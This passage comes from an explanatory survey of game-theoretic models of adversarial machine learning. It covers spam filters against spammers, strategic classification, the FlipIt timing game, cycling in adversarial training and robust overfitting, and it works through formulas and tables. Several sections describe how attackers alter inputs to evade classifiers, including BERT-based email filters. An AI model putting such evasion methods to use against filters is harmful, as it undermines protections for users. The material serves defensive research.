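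Brückner and Scheffer therefore drop the limits. If the sender can reach every point in the feature space, and his loss is smooth and convex, he has exactly one best reply to each w, apart from emails with identical features:

x′ = x + τw,

with one number τ for each email. He moves along w because that changes the score most for a given distance. The nested problem becomes a single one that standard solvers can handle, though it is still not convex, so a solver may stop at weights that no small change improves while much better ones exist elsewhere. The price is some realism, since the model may have the spammer send an email containing a word minus three times.

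### How far a prediction moves

With squared loss, the reply has a simple formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, give each input x a true value y, which the defender wants to predict, and a target z, which the data provider wants her to predict instead. He chooses x′ to minimise

(w·x′ − z)² + γ|x′ − x|²,

where the manipulation weight γ sets how much it costs him to move an input. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

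(w·x′ − z)w + γ(x′ − x) = 0.

Multiply both sides by w and write p = w·x for the honest prediction and p′ = w·x′ for the altered one. This gives (p′ − z)|w|² + γ(p′ − p) = 0, so

p′ = (γp + |w|²z) / (γ + |w|²).

The altered prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target. If γ = 1, |w|² = 1, w·x = 1 and z = −1, the prediction drops from 1 to (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The attacker stops halfway because his total loss there is 2, compared with 4 if he does nothing or moves the prediction all the way to −1.

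Smaller weights make the model harder to manipulate because moving an input a distance d changes the prediction by at most |w|d. Suppose the prediction of 1 came from one word with a weight of 1. If four words carry the same information, the defender can give each a weight of ¼. The prediction before the attack is still 1, but |w|² is now ¼, and the prediction after the attack is 0.6 instead of 0.

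### Planning for the reply

A defender with only one useful word has to trade accuracy on unaltered data for resistance to attack. Suppose the word's feature value is x = 1, the true label is y = 1, the attacker's target is z = −1, and the penalty on changing x is γ = 1. An ordinary predictor sets w = 1, which fits the original data perfectly, but the attacker's reply cuts the prediction to 0, for a squared error of 1. For any weight w, the prediction after the attacker's reply is (w − w²)/(1 + w²), which is largest at w = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A defender who anticipates the attack picks that weight and reduces the error to 0.63. If nobody attacks, however, she predicts 0.41 instead of the correct value of 1.

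If both sides chose at the same time, the only pure-strategy equilibrium would be w = 1 and x′ = 0, with an error of 1. Moving first lowers the defender's error to 0.63, just as it helped the owner of the strict/lenient filter. When the attacker has a single best reply to each w, moving first can't leave the defender worse off than a pure equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because she could commit to her equilibrium weights and he would answer with his equilibrium reply.

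### Solving the squared-loss game exactly

Finding the best w is harder when there are thousands of features. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) gave the first method that reaches the global optimum of the squared-loss game. The method is a bisection search for the lowest error the defender can achieve, and each step halves the range of possible values. Each step requires solving a semidefinite programme, a convex problem with a constraint on a whole matrix, and Wang and colleagues needed about 30 of them per game. They showed that one is enough, and then reduced it to a second-order cone programme, a simpler kind of convex problem.

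On synthetic data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the 2020 method took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite programme 178 seconds and the cone programme 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that the cone programme is more than 20,000 times faster than the 2020 method, but this leaves out the 0.41 seconds needed to decompose a matrix first. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 10,000 times.

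They also predicted the quality scores of 1,599 red wines after a simulated producer had altered the measurements to raise low scores. Predictors found by solving the game globally had lower average errors than both ridge regression, a standard method that ignores the producer, and a version of the 2011 approach that finds only local solutions. Like the simulated spammer of 2004, the producer behaved as the defender's model assumed.

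Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, build on a 2022 change of variables that makes the problem look much more ordinary. Let a = |w|²/γ and define

u = 2w / (√γ(1 + a)) and v = (a − 1)/(a + 1).

The prediction after the attack is then ½(1 + v)z + ½√γ(u·x), which is linear in u and v. Since |u|² + v² always equals 1, the defender is solving an ordinary least-squares problem whose only constraint is that (u, v) lies on the unit sphere. In the one-word example, the prediction becomes ½(u − v − 1). On the unit circle this is largest at u = 0.71 and v = −0.71, which corresponds to w = 0.41. Although a sphere is not convex, there are conditions that identify the global optimum of a quadratic objective on it.

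Wei and colleagues' solver alternates between fitting the data and moving the solution back onto the sphere. On a sparse problem with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, where only one entry in 10,000 was nonzero, it took 0.68 seconds, about 500 times faster than the cone programme's 342 seconds. On dense data it was only about twice as fast as the cone programme. An existing solver for the sphere version took 1.3 seconds on the sparse problem, and with 90,000 examples it was faster than the new solver, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0. Most of the gain over the cone programme on sparse data therefore came from the 2022 reformulation.

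These speedups are all for linear predictors with squared loss. Squared loss is also an odd model of a spammer's goal, since it penalises him for overshooting his target. A spammer who wants his email to score −1 would hardly mind a score of −3.

### Deep networks

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that an equilibrium exists when the defender moves first, choosing the weights of a neural network with a fixed structure and bounded weights against a worst-case attacker with a budget of ε. The loss under the worst attack varies continuously with the weights. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum, and the weights at that minimum are the defender's equilibrium choice. A Nash equilibrium in pure strategies also requires the weights to be the best reply to that particular attack,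 and Gao and colleagues say that no such equilibrium exists for networks of fixed structure.

The equilibrium network is the exact solution of the adversarial training problem. If training uses a margin loss (the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class), the network also classifies more attacked inputs correctly than any other network with the same structure. The theorem doesn't give a way to find this network, and the best network of a given structure may still be poor.

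The defender gains no advantage by moving first in this game, because it is zero-sum and she commits to a single network. Gao and colleagues compare three orders of play on a finite set of examples and report that the defender's loss is highest when she leads. In the one-word example, the leader gained because her opponent had costs of his own, which she could exploit by making manipulation less worthwhile.

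### An attacker who must keep his message

In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) return to text and limit how much the attacker may change the data. They start with a spam email saying that the reader's account has been compromised. Both a light rewording, "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it", and a string of random letters get past their filter. The random letters evade the filter more successfully, so an attacker without limits would prefer them, although nobody would click on such an email.

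Their model uses cosine similarity to compare the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to the original and altered emails. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The rewording scores 0.992 and the nonsense 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 rules out the nonsense. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' length. Once an email's vector scores as legitimate, the attacker can improve the score indefinitely by lengthening the vector, so strictly speaking he has no best reply. In practice the algorithm searches for points that satisfy the conditions for a local optimum.

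Benfield and colleagues trained on the oldest 2,000 messages in each of two collections, emails and Amazon reviews, and tested on later messages year by year. Their models, with and without the limit, beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year. Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model generally did worse than both on email, except in 2006, and struggled to beat logistic regression on the reviews.

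These comparisons use the best setting for each test year, chosen with hindsight, which makes the new models look better than they otherwise would. In follow-up tests with fixed settings and 100 random starting points, the reported distances imply that the median classifier scored within about 0.02 of the ordinary classifier in every year, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The limit more clearly improved consistency, because without it the classifier's quality depended heavily on the starting point.

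### What the advantage depends on

To plan for the attacker's reply, the defender needs to know his manipulation cost. In the one-word example, her best weight is √(1 + γ) − 1. The table gives her squared error after the attacker's reply if she ignores him, plans for γ = 1, or knows the true γ. If she ignored the word, her error would be 1 in every row.

| Attacker's true γ | Ordinary predictor (w = 1) | Plans for γ = 1 (w = 0.41) | Knows the true γ |
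|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.56 | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |

The defender would have done better to ignore the word if manipulation is much easier for the attacker than she believes (a true γ below about 0.41 when she plans for 1), and to ignore the attacker if it is much harder. Benfield and colleagues found a mild version of the harm from overestimating the attacker in real data. When they loosened the minimum similarity from 0.999 to 0.9, which lets the imagined attacker change more, the median classifier did worst. They suggest estimating the limit from pairs of original and altered messages, but admit that a defender will rarely have the originals.

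Planning is harder when there are several attackers with different costs γ. Suppose half of them have a γ of 0.25 and half a γ of 4. A defender who plans for the average γ, about 2.1, gets an average error of 1.19, again worse than ignoring the word, because the attackers with low γ do so much damage. The best single weight is about 0.22, which gives an average error of 0.79. If she could tell the two groups apart and use a different weight for each, her average error would be 0.52. Brückner and Scheffer let some emails matter more to the sender than others, but they leave out competition among senders.

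Ties can also remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose an advert and a phishing message earn a spammer the same amount after the cost of disguise, but the advert does the provider 1 unit of harm and the phishing message 10. A provider that expects adverts may suffer ten times the loss it planned for, so it is no longer sure to do at least as well by moving first as it would in the simultaneous game. It may be able to break the tie by making the filter slightly stricter on phishing. The ties that Benfield and colleagues prove are possible in their model are harmless, because the attacker shifts value from one feature to another without changing the email's score, and emails of the same class with the same score cause the defender the same loss.

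As with the strict/lenient filter, the defender must keep to her commitment. After the attacker replies to w = 0.41, the altered input is 0.5, and a weight of 2 would predict its true value perfectly. A provider that retrains on its latest mail will find that weight. The attacker's reply to it lowers the prediction to −0.4, and the defender's error rises to 1.96, about three times its value under the original commitment.

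## Who moves last when both sides keep updating

A provider leads if it commits to a weight of 0.41, but follows the spammers if it retrains on its latest mail. The attacker moves last against a filter that doesn't change for months, because he has time to study it. People who work in security often say this is always the case, but it is less clearly true when the provider retrains the filter every two hours.

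Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates relative to the other. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and a spammer changes his mail once a week. Mail designed to beat Monday morning's filter faces that filter for only two hours. His clicks for the rest of the week depend on the filters the provider trains in response, so a sensible spammer chooses mail that will lead to a filter he can tolerate. This makes him the leader, even if he didn't intend it, and the provider moves last. Some ride-share drivers have deliberately taken the leader's role by logging off together to create a shortage, then returning once the pricing algorithm had raised fares.

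### Fast and slow players

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. A typical subject is a loan applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise his score. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, credit a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues with introducing the problem. Most earlier models had the bank move first and assumed that applicants respond immediately and perfectly. Zrnic and colleagues instead let both sides learn gradually.

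Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs, each with one update by the slower side followed by τ updates by the faster side. If τ is large, the faster side has nearly reached its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side acts as a Stackelberg leader. They prove that average losses approach those of the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A defender who can choose her own speed can therefore choose which equilibrium she ends up in.

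A slow defender has a harder job than a fast one, who only has to retrain on whatever data she is currently getting. The slow defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, so she can't calculate how the attacker would respond to a model she hasn't tried. In the proof, she deploys a slightly randomised version of her model in each epoch, waits for the attacker's responses to settle, records her loss and uses it to adjust the model's weights. The proven bound on her average excess loss is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs.

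### When following is better

Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides can prefer the reversed order. In their linear example with one feature, x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it predicts an outcome with a true slope of 1. Applicants want a high prediction and can raise x by up to 2.

If the defender moves first, her slope is fixed when the applicants act, so each raises x by the full budget of 2. She anticipates this and cuts the slope to 0.2, so the applicants gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the applicants move first and raise x by m, she retrains to a slope of 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is then m/(1 + m²), which peaks at 0.5 when m = 1. They therefore raise x by only 1, she sets a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.2, and her loss from the manipulation (half the squared error) falls from 0.4 to 0.25. With a budget of 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

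The example depends on the model having no constant term, though. Because everyone shifts by the same amount, a fast defender whose model had one could subtract the shift.

The logistic-regression result is more general because it holds for any distribution of the original data. Only people whose true class is negative can alter their features, by up to B, and they want the classifier to accept them. Neither side does worse when the manipulators lead, and in some cases both do strictly better.

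Zrnic and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 data points, running 50,000 epochs with 200 fast updates in each. When B was half the distance between the centres of the two classes, both sides clearly did better with the manipulators leading if true positives made up 10% or 50% of the data. If true positives made up 90%, or if B was half as large, the two equilibria coincided. The pattern was similar in a second set of simulations, where the manipulators had no fixed limit on their changes but each change reduced their payoff. Both sides used the learning rules that the theory describes, so the simulations illustrate the theorems more than they test them.

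Zrnic and colleagues acknowledge that the same preference isn't guaranteed in other games. In the one-word game from the Stackelberg models, both sides do worse if the attacker leads. If he leaves any trace of the word, a retrained predictor scales up the word's weight and recovers the right answer, so his best move is to erase the word completely. The defender's error is then 1 instead of 0.63, and the attacker's total loss is 2 instead of 1.71.

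The strict/lenient filter game shows that it also matters whether the slow side can mix strategies. If each side must choose a single strategy, the defender loses 5 by leading. If she follows, the attacker hides, because she would tighten the filter if he went bold. She then stays lenient and loses only 2. But if the slow side is a large group of spammers and 29% of them go bold, that is just too few to make a strict filter worthwhile, so she stays lenient and loses 4.3. She would have lost only 3.6 by leading and announcing the odds of using each filter.

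### Whether a hostile attacker would cooperate

A spammer is one of the examples Zrnic and colleagues use, but several of their assumptions suit loan applicants better than criminals.

The most important assumption in the fast-defender theorem is that both sides' losses are counted only at the end of each epoch, after the defender has finished retraining. This is reasonable for a spammer who sends mail evenly all week, since a two-hour delay covers about 1% of the week. But a phisher who sends everything in the first hour finishes before the provider retrains, so he moves last even against a provider that reacts quickly. The fast defender also needs correct labels for the new data, and a user who falls for a phishing email may not report it for days.

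Attackers also choose their timing, but the model has them update at a fixed rate, which the defender can measure before choosing to update faster or slower. Zrnic and colleagues concede that if both sides can choose their speed, they first play a "meta-game" over who leads. If both want to lead, both may update so slowly that they never interact. The theorems also require a wide gap in speed, so they are of little use for opponents who update at roughly the same rate. A classifier on a weapon is probably the slower side anyway, because its owner may have to test it before every change.

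The other side must also be a "no-regret" learner, meaning that over time its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. When the defender is fast, the attacker must learn which mail triggers the mildest response from a filter that keeps changing. A patient organisation might manage this, but a gang that abandons its accounts every month may never gather enough experience.

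The model also treats all the manipulators as one player. In the linear example, they gain by holding back together. But each applicant would gain more by using his full budget while the others held back, since one person barely affects the slope. Rival spammers have the same incentive, so without coordination they would probably overuse a trick until the filter learned it, and the defender would lose the benefit of their restraint.

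Couto and colleagues get a less encouraging result from a model with many institutions and many users, in which each side gradually copies strategies that do well. Institutions set a low, medium or high bar. Users who would fail on their merits can improve at a high cost or fake their data at a lower one. Faster retraining can lead to a state where faking by unqualified users prevails. The advantage of making users lead doesn't arise because it depends on users planning for the institutions' reply, which they don't do in this model.

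### What the second mover sees

Meunier and colleagues proved that the worst-case game has zero duality gap, so the order of play need not matter there once both sides can randomise fully. Moving last in a zero-sum game therefore helps mainly when the second mover sees the first mover's definite choice.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much moving last is worth in one case. The attacker cannot query the defender's image classifier, so he builds altered images on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the defender's. Each side chooses either an ordinary model or a "defended" one, trained or modified to resist attack. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attacks generally worked better when both sides had chosen the same type.

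For one strong attack on ImageNet, these are the percentages of images that the defender's model got wrong:

| Attacker's substitute | Defender's model is ordinary | Defender's model is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the attacker doesn't know which model the defender chose, the equilibrium is mixed. The defender uses the ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker uses the ordinary substitute 5.3% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. If the defender has to reveal the model before the attacker moves, the defended model is the best choice, and the attacker responds with the defended substitute. The error rate is then 36.41%, so revealing the choice raises it by 0.34 percentage points. The defender sometimes uses the ordinary model in the mixed equilibrium because it is more accurate on clean images, even though the attack built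 on a defended substitute adds more errors to it than to the defended model (10.6 points against 8.1).

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the comparison for each of nine attacks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Revealing the choice hurt the defender by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, revealing the choice made no difference on CIFAR-10 and hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

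They conclude that transparency can do non-trivial damage to security, but their figures show only the damage from revealing which model is running, because their transparent defender must commit to a single model. If she published only the 21.5% probability, the attacker would get 36.07% with either substitute, the same as if she had revealed nothing. The loss from transparency is also small compared with the effect of letting the attacker use a defended substitute. Earlier tests had built attacks only on ordinary substitutes, and in the same study, allowing a defended one raised the error rate at equilibrium by 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. Researchers publish defended models for anyone to download, so a defender can't assume the attacker lacks one.

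Randomising doesn't protect the defender from an opponent who sees the result of the draw before acting. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) models one opponent who acts before the draw and another who acts after seeing it. In every round, the learner assigns probabilities to several classifiers, and an adversary who knows only those probabilities picks the next applicant. The learner then draws a classifier and shows it to the applicant, who alters his features to suit it. Randomising can therefore help the learner only against the adversary, who has to pick the applicant before the draw.

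Hiding the classifier can also lead to more mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), applicants who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students do when they go by last year's admission cutoffs. Applicants who can see the classifier leave their features unchanged if no change within their reach would get them accepted, so the decision-maker sees their true features. Applicants who are guessing may change them anyway. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that depends on how long applicants' memories are, or on how many different applicants can end up looking the same. If each past classifier gets 0.9 times the weight of the one that followed it, the memory factor is about ten.

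That is a worst-case bound for a decision-maker who doesn't randomise and is still learning the right rule, so it doesn't contradict the results on image classifiers. Shao and colleagues study applicants whose behaviour the decision-maker needs to predict, which secrecy makes harder. Fenaux and colleagues assume all the error rates are known from the start.

### How often to update

Zrnic and colleagues leave open what happens when both sides choose their own speed and updates are costly. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) had already studied a game of this kind in *FlipIt*, though for stolen passwords and hacked computers rather than classifiers. Two players compete for one resource, and either can take control at any moment at a fixed cost. Neither can see who is in control without making a move. A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

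Suppose an update costs the defender as much as one day of control, and a takeover costs the attacker four days. Both move at regular intervals, starting at a random time. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, her benefit is

1 − a/(2d) − k_D × d,

where d and a are the numbers of moves per day by the defender and the attacker, and k_D is the cost of her move. The middle term is the attacker's share of the time. He gets in during a fraction a/d of her intervals and, on average, holds the resource for half of each of those.

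At the Nash equilibrium, the defender updates every 8 days and the attacker attacks every 32. The attacker is in control 12.5% of the time, which exactly covers his costs, and the defender's benefit is 0.75. If their costs were swapped, their schedules would swap too, and the defender's benefit would be zero. The side with the lower cost per move acts more often and gets all the surplus.

The attacker at this equilibrium is indifferent between attacking and giving up, like the bold attacker facing an announced filter. If the defender updates slightly more often than every 8 days, each takeover is too brief to be worthwhile, and an attacker who knows her rate gives up. The defender's benefit then jumps to nearly 0.875. She gains more by committing to a slightly faster schedule than she could save with a slower one.

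The answer also depends on what the attacker can observe. If he learns the time of the defender's last update whenever he moves, he can attack just after each scheduled update and keep control almost all the time. The table uses the same costs.

| Defender's schedule | What the attacker knows | What he does | Her benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 8 days | Neither her rate nor her timing | Attacks every 32 days | 0.75 |
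| Just under every 8 days | Her rate | Drops out | nearly 0.875 |
| Every 8 days | Time of her last update | Attacks just after each update | about −0.125 |
| Just under every 4 days | Time of her last update | Drops out | nearly 0.75 |

The defender can also randomise the gaps between updates. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues report a benefit of 0.75 at this cost ratio when an update is equally likely at any moment, so that knowing when the last one happened does not help the attacker predict the next. Adding a fixed minimum wait before each random gap raises the benefit to 0.85. When the two sides' moves cost the same, these schedules earn only about 0.13 and 0.15, so timing helps much less than lowering the cost of updates. Bowers and colleagues therefore advise defenders to lower the cost of their own moves, for instance by running systems on virtual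 machines that they can restore in minutes, and to raise the cost of the attacker's moves, for example by splitting a secret key across several servers so that he has to break into all of them.

FlipIt is only a loose model of filter retraining. In FlipIt, a defender's move always restores full control, but a retrained filter may still miss the old trick, and a filter that spammers have learned to evade still stops a lot of other spam. The password version of the game is closer to the spammer's position. An attacker can check whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, but the owner who resets it doesn't find out whether anyone had stolen it. A spammer with a test account has the same advantage because he can check whether his messages get through, and he can easily plan his tests if the provider releases a new filter on the first of every month.

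## When repeated attack and retraining cycles and when it settles

However quickly a provider retrains, the contest may either settle or keep cycling. In the 2004 spam game, the defender's payoff kept alternating between two values. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar alternation in a model simple enough to show its cause.

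Adversarial training can be modeled as a game of alternating best responses. The attacker alters the data to harm the current classifier as much as possible. The defender trains a new classifier on the altered data, and the attacker then starts again from the original data.

### A weight that keeps changing sign

The classifier is linear. It gives each feature a weight and predicts class +1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. The defender chooses w to minimise

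average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) + ½λ|w|²,

where y is the true class and λ penalises large weights. Given the class, the features are independent. Feature i has a mean of μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the attacker may move each feature of each input by up to ε.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature robust if |μᵢ| is larger than ε, because the attacker then cannot push its class average past zero. Features with a smaller |μᵢ| are non-robust, but they may still be useful on clean data, since many weak features together can classify accurately.

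Suppose a single feature equals 0.5 for every +1 input and −0.5 for every −1 input, the attacker's budget is 1, and λ = 1. On clean data, the defender learns a weight of 0.5. The attacker does the most harm by pushing each input toward the opposite class, so he moves the +1 inputs from 0.5 to −0.5. The defender retrains on the moved inputs and learns a negative weight, because the +1 inputs now have negative values. The classifier now associates high values with class −1, so the attacker starts again from the original inputs and moves the +1 inputs from 0.5 to 1.5.

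| Round | Value of +1 inputs in training | Weight learned | Where the attacker then moves +1 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Every classifier in the table gets every attacked input wrong, and those with negative weights get the clean inputs wrong too.

The general proof follows the same steps. If the weight on a non-robust feature is positive, the strongest attack lowers its mean in class +1 to μ − ε, which is zero or less. A classifier trained on a feature with a negative mean gives it a negative weight, and in the next round the same argument applies with the signs reversed. But the same budget lowers a feature with a mean of 2 only to 1, so its weight goes from 0.5 to 1 after one round of retraining and stays there.

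Under the sign rule alone, the defender's weights could still converge, because those on non-robust features could shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues therefore prove a second result for data with many weak features and one robust feature, which matches the true class with probability p. The defender puts a substantial share of her weight on the weak features in every round if there are enough of them, each has a mean below half the budget and a bounded variance, and λ is large enough. Her weights then never converge. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the one-feature example, the mean is exactly half the budget, so the theorem does not apply, but the weight still alternates.

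### The equilibrium that the cycle misses

The same game has a pure-strategy equilibrium. In the one-feature example, the attacker moves the +1 inputs from 0.5 to 0 and the −1 inputs from −0.5 to 0. The feature then carries no information, so the defender gives it a weight of zero, and once she ignores it no other attack does more harm. The cycle starts because the attacker's strongest attack on a positive weight moves every +1 input past zero, which leaves a new pattern for the next classifier to learn.

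Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their game and that the defender's weights are the same in every equilibrium, with zero weight on each non-robust feature. Their attacker alters inputs even when he gains nothing by it. If changes were penalized at all, he would leave alone any feature the defender ignores, which is how Pinot and colleagues' result on the nonexistence of equilibria arises.

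A defender can reach these weights by planning for the attack that her new classifier will provoke instead of fitting the last one. For a linear classifier the worst attack has a simple formula, so she can put it straight into her training problem. In the example she minimises

1 − 0.5w + |w| + ½w²,

which rises in both directions from w = 0. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it puts no weight on non-robust features.

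In an experiment on synthetic data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time, alternating training classified every clean input correctly and every attacked input incorrectly, and its weights kept fluctuating. Optimal adversarial training classified 70% of both clean and attacked inputs correctly.

In a second test, linear classifiers distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, with an attack budget of about a quarter of the brightness range. By the tenth round, classifiers from optimal adversarial training were about 80% accurate under attack, and those from alternating training about 20%. When the budget reached half the brightness range, accuracy fell to zero for both.

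Both methods did about equally well when the defender made one small update after each attack. With two updates, the alternating method lost about 10 points of accuracy under attack, and with three, almost 20. The theorem assumes that the defender retrains fully each time, whereas adversarial training of neural networks usually takes one small step per batch of attacked images. So the theorem fits a provider that rebuilds its filter from the latest attacks better than it fits ordinary network training.

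### Learning rules that circle

Gradual adjustment does not always settle a contest. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of standard learning rules in which each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and shifts probability towards the options with the highest totals. A penalty for concentrating probability on few options keeps the player from jumping straight to the leading one.

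Players who follow these rules are no-regret learners, like those in Zrnic and colleagues' model. When two of them play a zero-sum game, their mixtures, averaged over time, approach equilibrium. But if the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, the mixtures they actually play keep returning close to where they started. The theorem holds for almost every starting point, even if the two sides use two different rules from the family.

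The proof tracks the two players' combined distance from equilibrium, using a suitable measure of distance. In a zero-sum game, one player's movement towards equilibrium exactly offsets the other's movement away from it, so the total stays constant and the players cannot spiral inwards. The learning process also preserves volume, so a set of nearby starting points may change shape but never shrinks to a point. A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 then implies that, from almost every starting point, the players repeatedly return close to where they began.

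If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. These results are proved for continuous time, in which players adjust at every instant.

In the filter game with the spiteful attacker, who gains whatever the defender loses, average play can match the equilibrium while actual play keeps cycling. At equilibrium, the filter is strict 80% of the time, the attacker is bold 30% of the time, and the defender loses 4.4. If the defender starts at 50% strict, the attacker starts at 30% bold, and both follow multiplicative weights, a well-known rule in this family, her probability of being strict swings between 50% and about 96%, and his of being bold swings between about 8% and 61%. Over each full cycle, she averages 80% strict and a loss of 4.4.

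The average does not protect someone attacked on a day when the filter is strict only half the time. If a new attacker notices the lapse and attacks boldly, the defender loses 6.5 that day, whereas she could lose no more than 4.4 to any attacker if the filter were strict a steady 80% of the time. The average is a fair summary for a provider facing many small attacks from an opponent who keeps to his learning rule, but it is much less informative when a single successful attack does most of the damage.

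The defender can benefit from the average by recording her past settings and using one drawn at random each day. Her overall probability of being strict then approaches 80%. As with any mixture, this works only if the attacker can't see the draw.

### Remembering every attack

In the one-feature example, the defender forgets each attack as soon as she trains on the next. If she instead trains on all the attacks so far, counting each round equally, her weights after successive attacks are −0.5, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, the equilibrium weight. Later attacks can still shift the weight, but by less and less as the attacks accumulate.

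In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner with a memory needs only a limited number of repairs, even if it does not know in advance which alterations are possible. The learner has a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns an alteration that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists.

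Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training examples one at a time and uses the oracle to attack each one. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm adds the altered example to its collection, with the correct label, and updates the classifier on everything collected. It stops after a full pass in which every attack fails.

The number of repairs depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers the learner may use. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by showing it one input at a time and choosing the correct label after seeing its guess. At least one classifier in the class must agree with all the labels the opponent has chosen.

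For example, suppose a filter scores emails and blocks everything above a cutoff, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The learner can guess so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining cutoffs, so it makes at most ten mistakes and the dimension is 10. If the cutoff can be any real number, there is always another cutoff between any two, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever and the dimension is infinite.

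With the best online learner, CycleRobust updates its classifier no more times than the Littlestone dimension, because each successful attack counts as a mistake and the learner can make at most that many. The number of calls to the attack oracle is roughly the Littlestone dimension times the number of training examples. Given enough training examples, the final classifier also resists attack on nearly all new examples.

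The limit on repairs also holds against a live attacker, even an imperfect one, who sees the current classifier and changes his methods. With 1,024 possible cutoffs, he can succeed at most ten times. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any learner, some attacker with some set of permitted alterations succeeds at least five times, even if the learner knows exactly what unaltered data look like.

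This guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class resists every permitted attack. In the one-feature example, no classifier does, because the budget is larger than the mean. Linear classifiers with real-valued weights also have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theorem does not contradict Balcan and colleagues' cycle. A defender in deployment must also learn the true label after each successful attack.

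Perfect oracles are also rare. Montasser and colleagues note that finding the worst alteration is generally intractable, and that common methods such as projected gradient descent can miss existing attacks. They prove that a learner can use an imperfect attacker in training to resist that same attacker later, but a stronger one may still succeed.

### When the defender learns too well

Adversarial training of neural networks often goes wrong without any cycling. After a certain point, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting.

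Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, explain robust overfitting as a game in which the defender becomes too strong for the attacker. Engineers usually cut the learning rate, the size of each update, partway through training. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, robust overfitting began right after this cut, no matter when it came, and never appeared when the rate stayed constant.

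They argue that smaller updates let the network memorise the attacker's alterations. For example, the attacker might add faint patterns typical of cats to a training picture of a dog. Before the updates are made smaller, the network calls the picture a cat. Afterwards it memorises that the picture is a dog, so it links some cat patterns with dogs. An attacker can then make it mistake a new picture of a cat for a dog by adding more cat patterns, which are easy to find.

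Several experiments fit this account. With the cut, the network later classified most of a set of early successful attacks correctly, compared with fewer than 25% without it. If attacks during training had often made the network mistake dogs for cats, attacks on new images after the cut more often made it mistake cats for dogs. Overfitting was also worst at a moderate attack budget of about 10/255, because weaker attacks left little to memorise and stronger ones were too hard to memorise.

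The remedies either restrain the defender or strengthen the attacker. Wang and colleagues cut the learning rate by less and trained the network to agree with a running average of its past versions. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 for one network type under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks.

| Training method | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack at the end | Clean accuracy at the end |
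|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.5% | 42.3% | 84.7% |
| Rebalanced training | 51.1% | 51.2% | 81.9% |

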